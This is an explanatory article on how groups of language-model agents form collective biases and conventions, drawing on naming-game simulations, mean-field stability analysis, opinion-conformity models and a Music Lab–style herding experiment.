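To simulate a game, a program picks two agents at random, looks up their probabilities in the table and draws a word for each. It then adds the round to both agents' records and drops the oldest round from any record longer than five rounds.

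This saves a great deal of computation. If a group of 24 takes 15 population rounds to agree, a live run needs 720 answers from the model. The full survey covers 44 combinations of model and word pair, with 1,000 groups for each, so running it live would take about 32 million answers at that rate. The 44 tables have only about 60,000 entries.

Flint and colleagues checked the method on Phi-4 with "his" and "her" by comparing the table with 1,000 generated answers for each of the 64 memory states that hold exactly three rounds. In their preprint, they report that four states differed significantly at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce.

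They also compared simulated groups with live ones of various sizes, using two word pairs for Phi-4 and one for Llama-3.1. The results matched closely, but with only 50 live groups at each size for Phi-4 and 20 for Llama-3.1, the comparison could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

### An equation for very large groups

In a very large group, chance averages out and an equation can replace the simulation. The mean-field equation used by Flint and colleagues tracks the share of agents in each memory state:

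dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

- xₖ is the share of agents in memory state k, and xᵢ and xⱼ are the shares in states i and j.
- t is time, in units that give each agent one turn on average (half a population round).
- Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after playing a partner in state j.

The term −xₖ removes the agents in state k that play, since playing updates their record. The double sum adds the agents that are in state k after playing, including any that started there. The product xᵢxⱼ is the probability that a randomly chosen agent is in state i and its partner is in state j.

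The policy supplies Pₖ(i, j). Suppose the words are M and Q, and agents in states i and j pick M with probabilities q(i) and q(j). The agent in state i then adds "M, Q" to its record with probability q(i)(1 − q(j)), and the other three outcomes follow the same pattern. (The preprint has a misprint in the case where both pick the second word. The probability should be (1 − q(i))(1 − q(j)), or the four cases would not add up to 1.)

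A five-round memory gives 1,365 linked equations, one for each state. Their only inputs are one agent's policy and the condition that every memory starts empty.

### A toy case

A smaller example can be solved by hand. Suppose each agent remembers only the last word it heard from a partner. It picks M with probability 0.99 after hearing M and 0.03 after hearing Q. With an empty memory, it picks each word with probability 0.5, so it would show no bias in the empty-memory test.

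Once every agent has played, let x be the share that last heard M. The mean-field equation becomes:

dx/dt = −x + 0.99x + 0.03(1 − x) = 0.03 − 0.04x

The share stops changing when 0.04x = 0.03, which gives x = 0.03/(0.01 + 0.03) = 75%. This state is called a fixed point. At this point, 1% of the 75% of agents that last heard M switch to Q, and 3% of the 25% that last heard Q switch to M, so 0.75% of all agents switch in each direction.

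The fixed point is stable because x falls when above 75% and rises when below. From an even split, the group gets halfway to 75% in about 17 turns per agent.

The group settles into a lasting mixture of M and Q instead of reaching consensus. M is three times as popular as Q, but two randomly chosen agents match only 62.5% of the time, and individual agents keep switching between the words. Even if everyone had last heard M, 1% of the agents would say Q on their next turn, and their partners would nearly always copy them.

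### What makes a consensus stable?

A group can reach consensus if its agents tend to ignore a stray word, which requires a longer memory. Suppose agents remember the last three words they heard and always repeat a word heard three times in a row. After two Ms and one Q, they pick M 90% of the time. After one M and two Qs, they pick Q 80% of the time. They usually follow the majority, but slightly more reliably when the majority is M.

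If a share m of all recent words was M, the share of M on the next turn is:

m³ + 3m²(1 − m) × 0.9 + 3m(1 − m)² × 0.2

This equals m at 0%, 100% and about 36%. M's share rises until everyone says M if it starts above 36%, and falls until everyone says Q if it starts below. M therefore has the larger basin of attraction, and a very large group that starts evenly split ends up saying M.

Both kinds of consensus are stable in this example. If everyone says Q and one agent says M by mistake, its partner remembers that M for three turns and has a 20% chance of saying M on each of them. One mistaken M therefore leads to 0.6 more Ms on average, so the mistake dies out.

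If agents instead picked M 40% of the time after one M and two Qs, each stray M would produce 1.2 more on average, and the stray Ms would multiply until the group no longer agreed on Q. If agents also picked Q 40% of the time after one Q and two Ms, neither consensus would be stable and the group would stay mixed.

Real agents have more complicated policies, but the researchers can test a consensus on one word in much the same way. They imagine a group in which every record contains only that word, disturb it slightly and calculate whether the disturbance grows. Its size eventually changes in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the equations near that consensus. The consensus is stable if λ is negative and unstable if λ is positive.

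The table shows the values from the preprint by Flint and colleagues for the three pairs discussed earlier. The strong word comes second in each pair.

| Pair | Llama-3.1, weak word | Llama-3.1, strong word | GPT-4o, weak word | GPT-4o, strong word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American / Mexican | 0.297 | −0.294 | −0.384 | −0.399 |
| White / African | 0.433 | −0.453 | −0.616 | −0.918 |
| straight / gay | 0.255 | −0.060 | −0.279 | −0.818 |

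With Llama-3.1, consensus on the weak word is unstable for all three pairs. For example, a small departure from "American" eventually doubles about every 2.3 turns per agent. This instability may also be why Llama-3.1 groups in the original experiments switched from Q to M without any committed agents.

With GPT-4o, a very large group could stay on either word, but it settles on the strong one because a group with empty memories starts in that word's basin of attraction. This is the more common situation, since consensus on either word is stable for all eleven pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4. With Llama-3.1, both are stable for only two pairs, which helps explain why its groups were so one-sided.

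When both conventions are stable, the eigenvalues do not determine which one a group settles on. GPT-4o groups return to "her" after a small disturbance faster than they return to "his" (eigenvalues of −0.766 and −0.615), yet groups that start with empty memories tend to settle on "his". To predict that result, researchers have to solve the equations or run a simulation from the start of the game.

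With two word pairs, large groups of Llama-3.1 agents keep using both words. For "less" and "more", consensus on either word is unstable (eigenvalues 0.207 and 0.169), so the group moves away from it. For "old" and "young", consensus on "young" is unstable, while consensus on "old" has an eigenvalue of practically zero, so small disturbances neither clearly grow nor shrink. Small groups can still agree on one of these words by chance. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, large well-mixed groups still did not agree in simulations of up to 100,000 population rounds, so it is unlikely that they only needed more time.

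### Is the bias really absent from the individual?

In the survey's simulations, a program pairs agents at random and looks up their choices in a table of one model's responses. The collective bias appears even though no language models interact, so it can be computed from a single agent, provided that someone has tested the agent with histories in its memory. The histories are necessary because the preference is missing from the table's entry for an empty memory but present in the other 1,364.

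The original study already contained the data needed to predict the group's choice between one pair of names, Q and M. Flint Ashery and colleagues published the choice probabilities of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 for every full five-round record of these names, and noted that the probabilities never change during a game.

The researchers nevertheless describe the bias as emerging from interaction. Quadir's press release on the survey goes further, saying that "no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal it". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the survey itself used single-agent measurements to predict group outcomes. It is a fair criticism of the usual evaluations, though, which test a model without any history of play.

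In the same press release, Baronchelli compares the problem to a traffic jam, which nobody can understand by studying one car. But someone who had measured how a driver reacts to the car in front, at every speed and distance, could simulate the jam. They would still have to run the simulation to see the jam, because no single reaction resembles one.

The same is true of the naming game, and this is the best argument for calling the bias emergent. Neither a single entry in the policy nor a simple average of all the entries identifies the winner. For example, averaging Llama-3.1's choices on the second turn would point to Q. A simple average fails because some memory states occur often and others almost never, and how often each occurs depends on what the other agents do.

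The winner also depends on the size of the group and on which agents meet, not only on their policy. Llama-3.1 groups reverse the preference for "straight" only when they have at least six members, and the same GPT-4o policy can favour "she" or "he" depending on who meets whom. Flint and colleagues therefore rightly attribute collective outcomes to the interplay between the agents' history-dependent policies and the dynamics of the group.

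However, "emergent" would be misleading if it meant that interaction adds a preference the agents lack. By the label-swapping argument, groups of identical agents that treated both words alike could not favour either one. The agents' policy determines how they respond to the histories they acquire through interaction.

Finding the bias in one agent is also hard in practice, because the table is manageable only when the game is very small. With two words and a ten-round memory, it would already need about 1.4 million entries. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents briefly justified their choices and remembered their partners' reasons. Groups of neutral agents still developed a bias, but free text allows far too many histories to list. In such cases, researchers would have to run groups or sample the histories that are likely to occur.

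Some other group tasks need much less information. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed each agent the current opinions of all the others and asked which of two opinions it supported. Their agents had no memory, so one number could describe the situation: m, the share supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the responses fitted the same curve:

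P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

P(m) is the probability that an agent supports the first opinion, β measures how strongly it follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning. Together, β and h predict whether a group can get stuck on the opinion its members lean against. Suppose β is 2. If h is 0.1, an agent that sees an even split supports the first opinion 60% of the time, but a large group that starts almost entirely on the second will stay there. If h is 0.3, that probability rises to 77%, and the group will move to the first opinion from any starting point.

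De Marzo and colleagues tested this prediction on 20 pairs of opinions per model, starting groups with about 95% support for the opinion the agents disfavoured. The calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs for which groups kept the disfavoured opinion from those for which they returned to the favoured one.

The leaning h is measured while the agent can see what others think, and such context can greatly affect what an agent does. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated social networks in which agents decided whether to share a post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. If 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, an agent did so at most 1% of the time. If 20 of 100 had, which is the same fraction, an agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

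Baumann and Starnini could closely predict how far posts spread in simulations with the live model when they measured an agent's response separately for each number of accounts. Their predictions were often badly wrong when they averaged over the number of accounts. They point out that they would expect accurate predictions if agents decide only on what they see and the measurement covers all of it. They conclude that a measured response depends on the agent's surroundings as well as on the agent.

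They used agents without memory and note that agents with memory would need a policy that depends on history. The naming-game survey used such a policy.

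## When does chance pick the winner, and when does a weak preference?

Whether chance or a weak preference picks the winner depends largely on the size of the group. In a small group, either name can win because a few early choices make up much of what the agents remember. In a large group, chance averages out and the weak preference makes the same name win nearly every time. How large the group has to be depends on the model, the names, and how strongly agents react to each other's choices.

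### Larger groups are more predictable

Flint and colleagues tested eleven word pairs in simulated groups of many sizes. The strong word won a larger share of runs as N grew, until it won every run that ended in agreement. The table shows the figures for GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African".

| Agents | Runs won by "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
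| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

In their 2025 preprint, Flint and colleagues gave 62.6% for groups of three, but the other figures are unchanged.

The group size at which the weak word stops winning varies widely. With Llama-3.1 and the words "short" and "tall", even groups of two settle on the same word in every run. With QwQ-32B and the words "Black" and "White", the weak word still wins some runs in groups of up to about 10,000. QwQ-32B agents start out nearly neutral on all eleven pairs, yet the strong word's share rises faster for some pairs than for others, so the threshold can't be worked out from the empty-memory test.

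In groups larger than the threshold, the strong word "always" wins in the sense that wins for the weak word are too rare to turn up in the simulations. A finite group still has some chance of agreeing on either word, because the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities never gives a word a probability of exactly zero. Even if 1,000 runs in a row end on the strong word, the weak word could have up to about a 0.3% chance of winning each run.

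Group size can also change which word is the strong one. The Llama-3.1 groups, for example, favour "gay" over "straight" only with six or more members. Very small groups tend to follow the starting preference, and an example with two agents shows why. If each agent picks "straight" 60% of the time when its memory is empty, both pick "straight" in 36% of first rounds and both pick "gay" in 16%. If agents repeat a word that has just matched, "straight" wins 69% of the games that the first round settles.

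In a larger group, an agent's next partner has usually had different encounters, so mixed records are common and the agents' responses to them affect the result more. Flint and colleagues describe the same change by how long groups take to agree. Small groups agree within a few population rounds, on whichever word gets ahead. At intermediate sizes, some runs end quickly while others stay mixed for a long time. In still larger groups, the few runs that end on the weak word typically take longer than the rest, and once groups are large enough, no runs end on it.

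The strong word's advantage also grew with group size when the researchers varied the memory length and temperature, and when they made the reward for a match equal to the penalty for a mismatch. The same happened when agents exchanged short reasons for their choices, but the researchers have not yet established whether groups can reverse a preference under those conditions.

### How sampling breaks a tie

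To find out how much of an outcome is due to chance, Tanaka built a simpler model named Quantized Simplex Gossip. "Quantized" means that agents communicate in whole labels, "simplex" is the mathematical term for the set of all possible lists of probabilities, and "gossip" refers to exchanges between random pairs. Each agent holds a probability for every label. An interaction has three steps:

1. The program picks a speaker and a listener at random.
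2. The speaker draws a label from its own probabilities and sends it.
3. The listener moves a fraction α of the way towards that label.

The third step can be written as:

new probabilities = (1 − α) × old probabilities + α × message

The message counts as 100% for the label sent and 0% for the others. If α is 0.2 and the listener gives A and B 50% each, hearing A raises its probability for A to 60%, and hearing B lowers it to 40%.

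When every agent starts at 50:50, the first speaker samples one label, A or B, and sending it tips the listener towards that label. When that listener later speaks, it is more likely to send the label it heard. Nothing pulls the group back to an even split, so these small random changes add up until one label dominates. This process is drift, since no agent prefers either label. It would not happen if speakers could send their full probabilities, because every listener would stay at 50:50.

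Tanaka measures agreement by averaging the agents' probabilities for each label, squaring these averages and adding them up. With two labels, the result, U, is 0.5 for an even split and 1 for full agreement. When every agent starts out evenly split between K labels, the first message raises U by:

(α² / N²) × (1 − 1/K)

In a group of eight with two labels and α = 0.2, one message moves the group's average for A from 50% to either 51.25% or 48.75%. In both cases U rises by about 0.0003. In a group of 800, the rise is 10,000 times smaller. If the speaker draws m labels and sends them together, the expected rise is m times smaller, because a longer message reflects the speaker's probabilities more accurately.

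If α is 1, the listener adopts the label outright. Tanaka shows that such a group is certain to agree eventually, and that each label's chance of winning equals its average share at the start. For smaller values of α, simulated groups also tended to settle on a winner, but there is no proof that they always do.

When α = 1, if every agent starts with a 50.5% probability of choosing A and has no other leaning, A wins 50.5% of runs, whether the group has eight members or 8,000. Copying sampled labels does not amplify a head start. In this model, the effect of a preference grows with group size only if the preference keeps influencing choices after the first turn.

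### Adding a weak preference

Tanaka adds a lasting preference by tilting what speakers say. Each time an agent speaks, the tilt multiplies the odds of the favoured label by eʰ. A speaker whose probability for A is p therefore says A with probability:

peʰ / (peʰ + 1 − p)

With h = 0.02, an agent that is evenly split says A 50.5% of the time.

The contest between preference and chance comes down to two quantities. If p now stands for the group's average probability for A, the tilt raises it by about αh × p(1 − p) in each population round. Sampling also makes it vary at random, with a variance of about α² × p(1 − p) / (mN). The push from the tilt is the same in a group of any size, but the random variation shrinks as the group grows. The factor p(1 − p) cancels when one quantity is divided by the other. Starting from an even split, the chance that A wins is then approximately:

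P(A wins) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−mNh / α))

The next table applies this formula with α = 0.2 and one label per message. The values are illustrative and do not come from measurements of a language model.

| Agents | h = 0.002 (a 50.05% preference) | h = 0.02 (a 50.5% preference) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52% | 69% |
| 24 | 56% | 92% |
| 100 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 800 | over 99.9% | practically 100% |

Chance influences the outcome more than the preference does in groups much smaller than α/(mh), and less in groups much larger than that. This size is 100 agents for the weaker preference in the table and ten for the stronger one. Tanaka calls the regime in which the preference decides "selection", a term from evolutionary theory.

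A higher α gives chance more influence, because each random label moves the listener further. Doubling α to 0.4 would lower the figure of 69% to 60%. Sending four labels at a time instead of one would raise it to 96%.

The empty-memory test can easily miss preferences this weak. Detecting a 50.5% preference at the 5% level would typically take about 40,000 answers, and detecting a 50.05% preference about four million, far more than the original tests with Q and M used. A preference too small for those tests to detect could therefore decide most games in a group of 24, if it acted on every turn.

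Whether this happened in the original experiments depends heavily on α. Single Llama-3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time. With α = 0.2, a lasting preference of that size would give a group of 24 about a 98% chance of ending on M, so it would not be surprising if all 40 groups did. With α = 1, agents are certain of the last label they heard, so the preference stops affecting their choices and M would win only 50.8% of runs. Llama-3.1 comes close to copying the last label after one round of play, but not after two mismatches, so neither value of α describes it well.

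The result for Llama-3 is harder to explain this way. Its answers plausibly allow a starting share for M of at most about 50.1%, which would give M only a 62% chance of winning in a group of 24 with α = 0.2. Explaining 40 wins out of 40 requires a chance of about 93%, which the formula reaches only if α is below 0.04. That seems implausibly low for agents that replace a fifth of their record every time they play.

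An uneven response to past play can act much like h from the second turn onwards, even if the agent is neutral at first. It would also favour the same name more reliably in larger groups. So if a collective bias grows with group size, the group could be amplifying either a starting preference or an uneven response.

### Tests with language models

Tanaka tested the model's predictions on groups of GPT-4o agents and groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. The agents repeatedly named the same object with meaningless labels such as "vokhg", and got no reward for matching. Each agent's prompt listed up to ten labels it had recently received as a listener. The listener also chose a label in each interaction, and the speaker's label entered the listener's memory only afterwards, so the listener could not react to the speaker's current choice.

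With three labels and groups of 2 to 32 agents, both models followed the predictions fairly closely. The early rise in U per interaction shrank roughly as 1/N², and the number of interactions needed to reach U = 0.9 grew roughly as N². For each model, a single value of α fitted to all the group sizes reproduced the curves well. In a separate test, groups of four GPT-4o agents chose from ten labels and sent between one and four at a time. The early rise in U shrank roughly as 1/m, as predicted.

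The samples were small, with five runs for each group size and ten for each message length. In the group-size tests, Tanaka also estimated U from one answer per agent, so the estimates are noisy for small groups. The results are better evidence for the general trends than for any exact value.

The runs also suggest that α = 0.2 is too low for these models. At that rate, a neutral group of eight choosing from three labels would need about 380 population rounds to reach U = 0.9, but the runs lasted only 30. Agents that agreed in that time probably moved much further towards each label they heard. If so, chance would influence them more than the illustrative table implies.

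Tanaka tested chance against preference more directly by having GPT-4o agents choose between the words "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied considerably from run to run in groups of eight, but "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800. The formula predicts this change, although testing the formula itself would require separate measurements of h and α.

The model is deliberately simple. It has no rewards, its labels are interchangeable unless a bias toward one is added, and every agent is equally likely to meet every other. It also assumes that agents pass on labels in proportion to their beliefs. This is doubtful for the original naming game, whose rewards favour always picking the name the partner is most likely to use.

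### Passing on a belief or exaggerating it

An older theory about human language shows how much this assumption matters. In iterated learning, each person learns a language from someone who learned it the same way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains of such learners. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it assigns to each possible language before hearing any speech. It then updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence.

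The learner still has to choose one language. It can sample from its beliefs, so that if it considers a language 70% likely, it adopts that language 70% of the time, or it can always adopt the language it considers most likely.

In one example, the prior favours the first of two languages by 60% to 40%. Each learner sees its teacher's response to a single object. For half of all objects, the correct response is the same in both languages, so the learner finds out nothing about which one the teacher uses. For the other half, the response indicates the teacher's actual language 95% of the time.

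If learners sample, about 36% of those whose teacher speaks the second language adopt the first, and about 24% switch the other way. These changes balance when 60% of learners speak the first language, which equals its prior probability. Griffiths and Kalish prove that chains of samplers converge to the prior however much data each learner receives, as long as learners can get from any language to any other. This happens because the prior affects every learner, while the influence of the starting language fades.

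If learners always choose the most likely language, they adopt the first whenever the response gives no evidence for either language. Then 52.5% of those taught by a speaker of the second language switch to the first, and only 2.5% switch the other way. In the long run, about 95% of learners speak the first language. The result is the same whether the prior is 51% or 90%, so a slight preference has the same effect as a strong one. In *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) also showed that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases into strong universal features of language.

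When learners always choose the most likely language, hearing more speech can weaken the prior's influence, because the evidence outweighs it more often. In Tanaka's model, longer messages instead strengthen a preference's influence, because they reduce the random variation that competes with it.

Griffiths and Kalish extend their results to very large populations in which each learner has a randomly chosen teacher. In the example, the share speaking the first language settles at 60% or 95%, depending on how learners choose a language. The population never agrees completely, because every new learner brings the same prior. A naming game usually ends in agreement, because an agent whose record contains only one name nearly always repeats it.

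Tanaka also considers speakers that are between sampling and always choosing the most likely label. These speakers raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results before drawing a label. With T = 0.5, a speaker that gives A a probability of 60% says A 69% of the time. Each message therefore tends to exaggerate any lead a label has, so the group moves away from an even split much faster than it would through drift.

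In the naming-game groups simulated by Flint and colleagues, a lead seems to reinforce itself. In a neutral group that only samples, the number of population rounds needed for agreement is proportional to the number of agents, N, so 1,000 agents take 100 times as long as ten. In the simulated naming games, the most common time to agreement grew only with the logarithm of N at intermediate sizes. The minimal naming game, where a lead also reinforces itself, has the same pattern.

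How quickly a preference overcomes chance as groups grow depends on whether agents exaggerate a lead or only sample. When agents exaggerate a lead, the winner depends on which side of a tipping point the group reaches early on. Random variation in that early position shrinks as 1/√N, while any steady push towards one name stays the same, so the strength of the push relative to chance grows with √N. In the formula for groups that only sample, the corresponding quantity, mNh/α, grows with N.

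The GPT-4o figures for "White" and "African" fit the √N pattern better than the formula for sampling groups. In groups of ten, "White" won 28% of runs. Extrapolating from that figure to groups of 100, the sampling formula predicts that "White" would win 0.008% of runs, while the √N pattern, with normally distributed random variation, predicts about 3.3%. In the simulations it won 1.9%. This is a rough comparison based on one word pair, but it suggests that early luck can matter in much larger groups than the sampling formula implies.

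## How much do early accidents decide the outcome?

In some of the original experiments, early accidents had no visible influence on which name won, but in others they may have decided it. All 40 groups of Llama-3 agents settled on M, whereas Claude's groups split 26 to 14. Comparing identical runs gives an idea of how much bias and path dependence each contribute, because bias makes the runs end alike and path dependence makes them end differently.

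One way to compare these cases is by the chance that two runs picked at random ended on different names. From the counts that Flint Ashery and colleagues published for Q and M, that chance is 0% for Llama-3, 18% for Llama-2 and 47% for Claude. For Llama-3 with F and J, which split 24 to 16, it is 49%. An even split of 20 to 20 would give 51%, so accident could have decided nearly everything in Claude's result and the F and J result. Even when one name won all 40 runs, accident could still have played some part, since the weaker name could have up to about a 7% chance of winning each run.

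Early accidents alone cannot produce a lasting skew, because they help both names equally often if agents treat the names alike. Path dependence can therefore explain Claude's 26 to 14 split, but not the splits of 40 to 0 or 36 to 4.

### How an early lead becomes locked in

Suppose an urn contains one ball marked M and one marked Q. We draw a ball at random, put it back, add another ball with the same letter, and repeat. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. If the first draw is M, the urn then holds two Ms and one Q, so the next draw is M with probability two thirds.

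Nothing pulls the urn back towards an even split, because M's expected share after a draw always equals its current share. Each new ball also matters less than the one before. The first added ball moves M's share by 17 percentage points, and the thousandth by at most 0.1. The share therefore settles at a level that depends heavily on the first draws. The letter drawn first ends up with a majority in 75% of runs, and a letter drawn 20 times in the first 30 draws does so in about 96%.

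Early draws can overcome a head start, but in the long run they can't overcome a lasting difference in how many balls each draw adds. If the urn starts with three Ms and one Q, M usually wins, but Q still ends up with a majority in one run out of eight. If the urn starts evenly but gains two Ms for every M drawn and only one Q for every Q drawn, M's share is certain to approach 100%, even if the first few draws are all Q.

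A naming game differs from the urn because each agent's prompt includes only its recent encounters. After five more rounds, an agent's first encounter is no longer in its prompt and can affect the game only through the choices it led to. A name's lead therefore lasts only if agents keep passing it on through new choices.

The effect of an early accident does not last when agents have no record of play. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, had groups of ten agents choose from ten made-up labels for 200 rounds, using five models of 1.1 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 45 runs without a record ended in agreement. When agents could see their last three or ten rounds, all 90 runs reached full agreement at least once.

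An early lead can spread to a whole group and still not last. Most groups kept their agreement, but groups of Qwen2.5-14B, a model from Alibaba, often lost it. They agreed in the final round in 6 of 18 runs, compared with all 18 for both the smaller 7B version and the larger 32B version. The 14B groups ended in agreement less often with a ten-round memory (one of nine runs) than with a three-round memory (five of nine).

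### Parallel worlds of songs

The best-known experiment on early accidents among people is the Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. They built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. *Of Songs and Men* puts the number of participants at 14,341, mostly teenagers. Some of them could see how often others had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these participants into separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

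The same song could succeed in one world and fail in another, but quality still mattered. *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009) reports that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, though any other result was possible.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted this design for language models. They generated 48 new songs with the music program Suno, so that no model would know from its training which ones were popular. The agents read titles and lyrics but heard no music. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres, and took one turn:

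1. It looked at all 48 titles and picked four.
2. It read the lyrics of those four songs and decided which of them to recommend, if any.
3. The program added its recommendations to the songs' counts before the next agent's turn.

The researchers set up 17 worlds for each of 13 models. One was an independent world of 1,440 agents that saw no counts, and its results measure each song's intrinsic appeal to that model. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each. In eight of these, the titles were in random order with the counts beside them (weak influence). In the other eight, agents also saw the counts, but the most recommended titles came first (strong influence). Each model therefore had 12,960 agents, for a total of 168,480.

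Unlike in a naming game, agents got no reward for matching each other, and some songs were more appealing than others. The agents also had no memory of their own, because the public counts recorded the history.

### Two ways to measure the effect

Hashemi and colleagues first calculated each song's market share, meaning its share of all recommendations in a world. They then measured how far each influence world departed from the independent one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

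D = Σᵢ p(i) ln[p(i) / q(i)]

Here p(i) is song i's share in the influence world and q(i) is its share in the independent world. D is zero if the shares are identical. If there were only two songs, equally popular in the independent world, an 80:20 split in the influence world would give a D of 0.19. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added half a recommendation to every song's count.

Their second measure, unpredictability (U), compares the influence worlds with each other. For each song, they averaged the absolute difference in market share over all 28 pairs of worlds. U is the average of these values over all 48 songs.

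D and U together distinguish a collective bias from an accident. If all eight worlds recommended only the same obscure song, D would be large but U would be zero, which would indicate a collective bias. If each world settled on a different song, both measures would be large, which would indicate an accident.

The values of U are small and hard to interpret. Multiplying them by 24 (half the number of songs) gives the fraction of one world's recommendations that would have to go to other songs to match another world's.

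### What happened to the songs

Hashemi and colleagues found that, on average, the models diverged from their independent choices about nine times as far as people did under weak influence, and about four times as far under strong influence. Strong influence increased divergence in 12 of the 13 models. Compared with the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, the other eight diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence.

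The worlds also differed greatly from each other. For the non-reasoning models under strong influence, U averaged 0.0292, which means about 70% of one world's recommendations would have to change to match another's. For random halves of the independent worlds, the figure was only 7%. Different worlds of the same model had therefore mostly settled on different songs, which a shared bias cannot explain.

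All 13 models were less predictable than people under weak influence. Under strong influence, three of the reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people.

To measure the effect of early choices directly, Hashemi and colleagues compared a song's market share among the first 30 agents in the same world with its intrinsic appeal as predictors of its later popularity. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. The figures for intrinsic appeal use each world's overall market shares.

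| Population | Weak: first 30 | Weak: appeal | Strong: first 30 | Strong: appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning models (mean) | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Non-reasoning models (mean) | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The first 30 agents were the better predictor for every model under strong influence and for every model except GPT-5 under weak influence. For people, they were the better predictor only under strong influence.

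Early and later agents are copies of the same model and share its tastes, so a high correlation with the first 30 agents is not due to accident alone. But shared tastes should also show up in the independent world. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, later agents reproduced the early market shares almost exactly under strong influence, and the songs' intrinsic appeal hardly mattered.

Two changes to the procedure made little difference to the overall pattern. Lowering the non-reasoning models' temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 slightly increased their average divergence, from 1.62 to 1.75. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the average divergence of all 13 models from 1.19 to 0.75. Even then, about 48% of recommendations in one world would have to change to match another, down from 57%.

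### Do groups recover from a bad start?

An early accident matters less if later choices correct it. To test whether this happened, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked which half better matched the songs' intrinsic appeal.

In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds, people's choices brought popularity closer to appeal over time. The correlation between the two rose from 0.63 in the first half to 0.77 in the second under weak influence, and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the language models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Each model world ended after 720 agents, so the models might still recover over a longer run.

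More capable models were less susceptible to herding. The researchers measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks and ranged from 1 for Gemma 3 4B to 48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rank correlation between a model's score and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, the latter just short of statistical significance. However, the reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the others 11, so with 13 models it is hard to separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability. Even when a model was less susceptible, its groups did not always correct themselves.

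The comparison with people is much less reliable than the comparison between models. People in the Music Lab listened to different songs, chose how many to try, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. In the weak-influence condition, they also saw the songs in a grid, whereas the models saw a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark and say a matched experiment with people is needed to rule out these differences as the cause.

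People strongly favoured songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, while most of the models chose almost evenly from all positions. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) cites a follow-up experiment by Hogg and Lerman in which position had twice the effect of social influence. Some of the herding among people under strong influence may therefore have come from choosing songs near the top of the page. If so, the comparison in that condition understates how much more the models responded to popularity itself.

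### Starting with a majority

The song experiment left each world's early history to chance, but De Marzo and colleagues chose the starting point. They started groups of 50 agents from seven different splits between two opinions and ran each split 25 times. The agents saw everyone else's current opinion but had no memory.

One test used Gemma 3 27B and the opinions "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved to the first opinion. When 35 of the 50 agents started with the second, some runs ended on the first opinion and others on the second. When 45 started with the second, nearly every run ended there, even though the model was biased toward the first.

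This did not work for every opinion or model. Gemma groups always moved to "renewable energy", however many agents started on "fossil fuels". Groups of Llama 3.1 8B always moved to "gender self-identification".

Whether a majority can hold a group depends on how strongly agents follow others (β) and how strongly they lean towards one opinion (h). In a very large group, it is possible only if β is greater than 1 and the leaning is smaller than:

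√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, this limit is about 0.27. The same theory gives the size of the majority needed, as in these examples for β = 2:

| Leaning towards the first opinion (h) | Chance of choosing it when the group is evenly split | Initial majority needed to hold the group on the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | just over 50% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 71% |
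| 0.3 | 77% | no majority is enough |

By this test, De Marzo and colleagues found that groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could be stuck on the opinion their members lean against in more than 60% of the 100 opinion pairs. The share was about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

They also measured how three models responded in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, agents followed the majority at least as strongly and tended to lean less towards either opinion. It should therefore be no harder, and possibly easier, to keep a larger group on the disfavoured opinion. This is compatible with the finding that larger naming-game groups are more predictable. In both cases, chance has less influence as the group grows, so the result depends more on the starting point and the agents' responses.

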